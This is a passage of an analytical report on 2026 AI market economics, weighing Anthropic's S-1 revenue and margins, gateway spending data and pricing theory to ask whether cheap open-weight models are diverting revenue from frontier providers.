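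Vercel's July figures give a rough test of whether open-weight models are diverting spending from closed ones. Volume on its gateway rose by 59% and the average price fell by 13.6%, so total spending rose by about 37%. Subtracting the open-weight share of spending, which more than doubled that month, leaves a rise of about 30% for closed models. Any diversion was therefore smaller than the growth in demand for closed models. But some of that growth may have come from customers who were new to the gateway, and closed models include cheap ones such as GPT-5-Nano.

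The picture on OpenRouter is less clear, because two estimates in Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* are hard to reconcile. The first is that the marketplace's token volume nearly tripled after March 2026, while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. OpenRouter charges a flat fee of about 5% of what customers spend, so these figures imply that spending rose by only about 20%. Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of use to more than half over the same period. If their share of spending also grew from almost nothing to more than a sixth, all the other models together must have lost revenue. The second estimate is that OpenRouter's own revenue grew by 29% a month for four months. Spending would then have risen about 2.8-fold, enough for revenue to have grown for both Chinese open-weight models and the others.

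The best evidence would be customers' bills from frontier providers before and after they adopted a cheaper model, but companies seldom publish these. Lindy's move from Anthropic to DeepSeek plainly diverted spending from a frontier provider, as did Thomson Reuters' decision to move document review from Claude to its own model. Neither example shows how common such moves are, so the next best evidence is the providers' own revenue.

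### Revenue and margins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares on a stock exchange. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). An amended filing a week later added the third quarter (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). In the table, second-quarter revenue was calculated from the half-year total and that quarter's growth rate. Adjusted operating income excludes pay in shares and charitable contributions.

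| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | about $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million profit | $2.2 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $536 million loss | $2.5 billion |

By the same calculation, first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion. Revenue therefore grew by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms.

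The slowdown came just as customers were cutting costs, so diversion to cheaper models is a plausible cause. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other explanations. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable had problems over how it retained customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also claim that use dips in the third quarter every year. A customer who left for Astra because it was better would have reduced Anthropic's revenue, as would one who left for DeepSeek, but the Astra customer would still have been buying a frontier model.

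Sales then picked up. Anthropic's annual run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is $6.75 billion a month, 19% above the third-quarter monthly average. Before the filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reported that the run rate had risen from $47 billion to $65 billion "in a matter of months". However, one strong month can inflate a run rate, and Anthropic warns in the filing of a possible sharp slowdown, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

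These figures rule out a collapse in demand, but they don't measure how much business went to cheaper rivals. Anthropic's total would have been the same if a tenth of its second-quarter business, worth about $1.2 billion a quarter, had moved to those rivals over the summer and its other sales had grown by $6.6 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from spending that customers can easily move elsewhere. In the first half, about 80% of revenue, or about $13 billion, came from customers who pay by usage through the API, the connection that lets their software call the model (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*). Subscriptions and everything else brought in some $3.3 billion. A good deal of the API revenue probably comes from coding, since Anthropic received more than 80% of the coding spending on Vercel's gateway in July. Little of it may come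 from the most expensive model, Fable 5, which accounted for only 11.4% of spending on Anthropic among Ramp's customers. A customer who leaves Anthropic is therefore often leaving a mid-priced model.

The margins depend heavily on which costs they include. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or 55 cents per dollar of revenue. The 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must therefore leave out most of that computing. If it counts only the cost of answering customers, that cost is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and training, research and other computing cost roughly another 40. Anthropic could then cut its prices a long way and still cover the cost of each call, but it would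 have much less left to pay for training.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from about 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Deutscher attributes a $5 billion charge in the third quarter to an unexpected need for computing hardware, which Anthropic had to buy at a premium. The company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A provider losing more work than it gained would be unlikely to need extra hardware at short notice to serve customers, though some of the hardware may have been for training.

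OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and it calculates the revenue figures it announces differently from Anthropic. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts only its share of about 20 cents as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar (Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). If each company sold $10 billion of tokens, $3 billion of it through partners, Anthropic would report $10 billion and OpenAI about $7.6 billion. Anthropic's method also lowers its margin, because Anthropic records the partner's share as a cost.

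The evidence on OpenAI is therefore limited to particular platforms. Spending on its discounted GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra rose on OpenRouter in August, but customers on Vercel's gateway were moving towards OpenAI's cheapest models. A customer who switches from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5-Nano still counts as an OpenAI customer, but OpenAI earns far less from the same work.

### The cost-cutting of mid-2026

In spring 2026, some technology companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of good work, and using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded AI use. The trend was fading by late July, according to O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate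 fad*.

Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain told O'Brien that big clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. If that bill doubled every two months for a year, it would reach $256 million a month. Customers would have had to slow down even if nobody had released a cheap model, so cheap rivals don't account for all of the cost-cutting.

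The amounts also vary widely between companies. Wang's $200 a month is $2,400 a year, about a hundredth of what Huang recommended for a highly paid engineer. A company spending close to Huang's figure could save a lot by cutting waste, while one closer to Wang's might care more about whether its developers finish their work.

Some of the other critics in the article had a commercial interest in what they said. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that customers of the big model companies give up their data as well as their money, while promoting Microsoft's own approach. Hassan El Mghari, who said high prices had put companies off rewarding heavy use, works for Together AI, which supplies open-weight models. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, has less obvious reason to favour cheap models, and it also recommended more disciplined spending.

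The Financial Times had described the same change in June. Its report, summarised in PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), attributed higher bills to agents, which need more computing than chatbots, and to a move from flat subscriptions to per-token charges. Companies responded by capping use, asking staff to match the model to the task, switching to older, cheaper models, and adopting open-weight ones.

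These measures have very different effects on a provider. The table applies three of them to the provider that sells 100 units at $5. It assumes the provider's older model costs half as much, roughly the price gap between Fable 5 and the other Anthropic models that Ramp's customers bought.

| What customers do | Provider's revenue |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | $500 |
| Cap use, cutting it by a fifth | $400 |
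| Move 60 units to the provider's half-price model | $350 |
| Move 60 units to a rival's cheap model | $200 |

The Financial Times report also said that Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. That comparison was in tokens, so American companies could still be receiving most of the money. The report credited the low prices partly to cheap energy in China, but that can't explain why American companies also host these models cheaply in the United States.

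*硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese site 凤凰网, describes a Wall Street Journal report of 24 July. In the report, the head of the data-analysis company Hex said that about half of its customers had connected Moonshot's Kimi to their work within two weeks. This shows that customers can try a new model quickly, but those who connected Kimi may still use Claude or GPT. The head of Pylon, a customer-support company, called the competition a bloodbath and said customers had no loyalty at all. Pylon had received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one AI supplier so far that year, $65,000 from another and $10,000 from a third.

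The commentary's conclusion that American businesses were collectively giving up their heavy spending on models is exaggerated. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter that had just begun. Many companies were plainly looking for savings, but others, or other departments of the same companies, were still buying more.

*企業棄「最強」投「最省」，高達 80% 算力將轉向平價小模型* (TechNews, 2026) predicts in its headline that up to 80% of computing will shift to cheap small models. The article discusses comments by Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong, but the 80% figure in the headline refers to companies in general, not to Coinbase's own work. A share of computing is also very different from a share of revenue. In the 100-unit example, a cheap model that handled 80% of the volume would receive about 14% of the spending. Coinbase kept its total costs flat while its token use grew, but that doesn't show whether it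 paid frontier providers more or less.

### How providers respond

A provider can sell its own cheap model to keep customers who no longer need the frontier model. This recovers very little revenue directly. If the provider in the example kept the 60 departing units at $0.20 each, it would earn $212 instead of $200. But those customers could later send harder jobs to the frontier model without approving a new supplier.

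The cheap model is more attractive to the provider when hardware is scarce. Moving work to a smaller model frees processors, which the provider can use to serve new customers at the full $5. If enough customers were waiting, the provider could replace the lost revenue without buying more hardware. Once hardware is plentiful, the freed processors may sit idle, and the lost revenue would not be replaced.

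Anthropic has widened its price range. Before its autumn price cuts, Fable cost about ten times as much per token as Haiku, and it now costs eighty times as much for fresh text. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a similar pattern across the market between 2020 and 2026. It estimates that prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, while flagship prices did not fall steadily because buyers paid extra for reasoning. Haiku's price fell 90% in about a year, compared with the 47% implied by the paper's rate for the cheapest models. The estimates for the separate price levels are based on only 62 prices in total, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the widening gap matches sellers' price lists.

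A cheap model can threaten a rival's more expensive models as well as its cheapest one. On *ExtractBench Pro*, Meta's Muse Ember did slightly better than Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at less than a third of the price, while Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 cost about as much as Ember and did far worse. For this kind of work, Ember therefore competes mainly with Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model, where the company has more revenue to lose. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to sell tokens at a price that would hurt a company that sells little else.

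Some discounts, such as Pylon's free tokens and the private terms large customers negotiate, don't appear on any price list. Heavy users can also pay less per token through subscriptions. Anthropic's Pro plan costs $20 a month, while its Max 20x plan costs $200 and allows twenty times as much use. A customer who uses the full allowance therefore pays half as much per token on the larger plan.

Providers can also lose revenue without losing any work, by cutting prices to keep customers who might switch. If the provider in the example cut its price from $5 to $4 and kept all 100 units, its revenue would fall from $500 to $400, and the cheap model's share would still be zero. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this has happened in China, where industry reports describe DeepSeek as the anchor for API prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. Measuring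 only the work that moves to cheap models would therefore understate the revenue that frontier providers lose because of them.

The same survey predicts that profits will move from tokens to the products built around them. A coding tool that stores information about a company's software, or an agent connected to its files and approval rules, is harder to replace than a model that handles each call separately. A provider could charge for that product even when the tokens it uses are cheap. This strategy works poorly for the firm's message sorting, which needs no memory of previous work and can be switched to another model with a small code change.

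### What pricing theory predicts

A seller of language models doesn't know what each answer is worth to the buyer. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, study how a single seller should set its prices in that position. In their model, a buyer has many tasks, and accuracy on each one depends on the number of tokens it receives:

accuracy = xᵅ × yᵝ × (b + z)ᵞ

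Here x is the number of input tokens, y the number of output tokens, z the amount of fine-tuning, and b the model's ability without fine-tuning. The exponents add up to less than one, so each extra token helps less than the one before. The buyer multiplies the accuracy on each task by what that accuracy is worth and adds up the results.

Buyers differ in both how many tasks they have and how valuable those tasks are. When all of a buyer's tasks are equally valuable, a single number sums up that buyer's demand:

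demand = w × s^(1 − α − β)

Let w be the value of each task and s the number of tasks as a share of the largest possible workload, and suppose α and β add up to 0.5. A law firm with w = 1 and s = 0.04 has a demand of 0.2, and so does a firm that sorts messages with w = 0.2 and s = 1. In the efficient solution, both use the same total number of tokens, but the law firm uses 25 times as many on each task because it has a twenty-fifth as many tasks. A seller that sees only the total can't charge the law firm more, even though each answer is worth more to the firm.

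A seller that wants the highest profit won't serve everyone. If it knows how values vary among buyers but not what any one buyer's value is, it should serve a buyer only when:

w − (1 − F(w)) / f(w) > 0

F(w) is the share of buyers whose value is w or less, and f(w) measures how common that value is. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side becomes 2w − 1, and the seller turns away every buyer whose value is below 0.5. Some of those buyers would pay more than their tokens cost to produce. But a price low enough to attract them would also be available to buyers who would have paid more, so the seller makes more profit without them.

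This is a reason to expect that much of the use of cheap models is new. If the frontier provider had set its price above what low-value buyers would pay, a cheap rival could serve them without reducing that provider's revenue.

The 2025 paper has only one seller, so it doesn't cover competition from a cheap open-weight model. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin expects low-value users to adopt such a model and high-value users to stay with the premium one. He expects users in between to be tempted to leave or to split their work, so the premium seller should lower its prices for them.

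Smolin also points out that developers pay a simple price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. In the theory, a seller would choose such prices to attract as many users as possible, even if that lowers short-term profit. A provider that has done this already serves many low-value users, so it has more of them to lose than the single seller in the paper.

Events in 2026 fit part of the prediction. Anthropic cut the price of Fable by a fifth, the cost of running Opus by about 40% and the price of Haiku by 90%. The buyers with the most demanding work got the smallest reduction, as predicted. But the largest went to the low-value users whom Smolin expects a premium seller to lose, so Anthropic seems to be competing for them. The theory also takes the cost of a token as given. If Haiku 5.5 is much cheaper to run than its predecessor, Anthropic may have cut the price just because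 it could still make money at the lower price.

### Can premium work pay for the next model?

A provider has to recover the cost of training a model before a newer or cheaper one replaces it. Suppose the next frontier model costs $10 billion to train, brings in $3.3 billion a month, and costs half of that revenue to run. The provider recovers the training cost in six months. If cheaper rivals take 60% of the work from the start, revenue and running costs both fall by 60%, and recovery takes 15 months.

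Pessimists have good reason to think that 15 months is too long. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a frontier model may have less than half a year before a cheaper model can do the same work. API customers can leave at any time, and each new open-weight model can do harder tasks at low prices. Classification and extraction were the first tasks to move to cheaper models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have begun to take on agentic work, and ordinary coding could follow. Kedrosky already expects growth to slow "as the coding era ends".

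On this view, a provider could still sell its best model, but never at a high enough price for long enough to pay for training it. It would have to raise money from investors, fund research from another business or train new models less often. Cheaper models might then improve more slowly too, since many of them are trained on frontier models' answers.

Anthropic has little room to slow down because it has committed to buying so much computing. EconoTimes puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year from November 2026. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, it would need average revenue of nearly $200 billion a year, about 2.4 times its October run rate. If the average price per token fell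 by 40% and stayed there, Anthropic would have to sell about four times as many tokens to earn that much.

Optimists can answer that frontier providers don't need to keep today's work, because each new model makes other work possible. Customers can weigh the price of a model that finishes a day of programming against a programmer's wages, so a company may gladly pay $100 for that even if sorting a message costs almost nothing. Azhar's figure also supports this argument, because it means customers move to new models within months and spend heavily on them. Anthropic's sales also accelerated in October, after a summer of cost-cutting and in the same month it cut Haiku's price.

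Short routine work may also have been a small part of the business to begin with. Sorting a million messages a month on Fable 5.2 costs the firm $4,400. Anthropic would need about 1.5 million such customers to reach its October run rate. Some routine pipelines are much larger, but the comparison suggests that providers could lose most simple labelling and little revenue, as long as they kept the customers who use agents all day.

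Anthropic plans to do more than sell better agents. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a bet on models that help build their successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such models. Deutscher reports that Anthropic believes its models will soon be able to speed up AI development "dramatically". That might make the next model cheaper to train, or keep the company far enough ahead to charge a premium. But other laboratories are trying to do the same, and faster research could also help makers of cheap models catch up.

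So far, the revenue figures support the optimists' view of the size of demand. They are weaker evidence on whether the premium will last, because Anthropic's growth has come partly from customers adopting AI for the first time, which each customer can do only once. The optimists' case also depends on customers continuing to buy work that costs much more than a rival's version. Ramp's customers have shown some reluctance to pay for the most expensive model, and DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway in July.

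If premium sales disappoint, some providers can wait much longer than others. Google and Meta can pay for training with advertising revenue. Anthropic can't, but it had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Kedrosky. That would cover about 14 months of its computing commitments, at their average rate through 2030, if customers paid it nothing.
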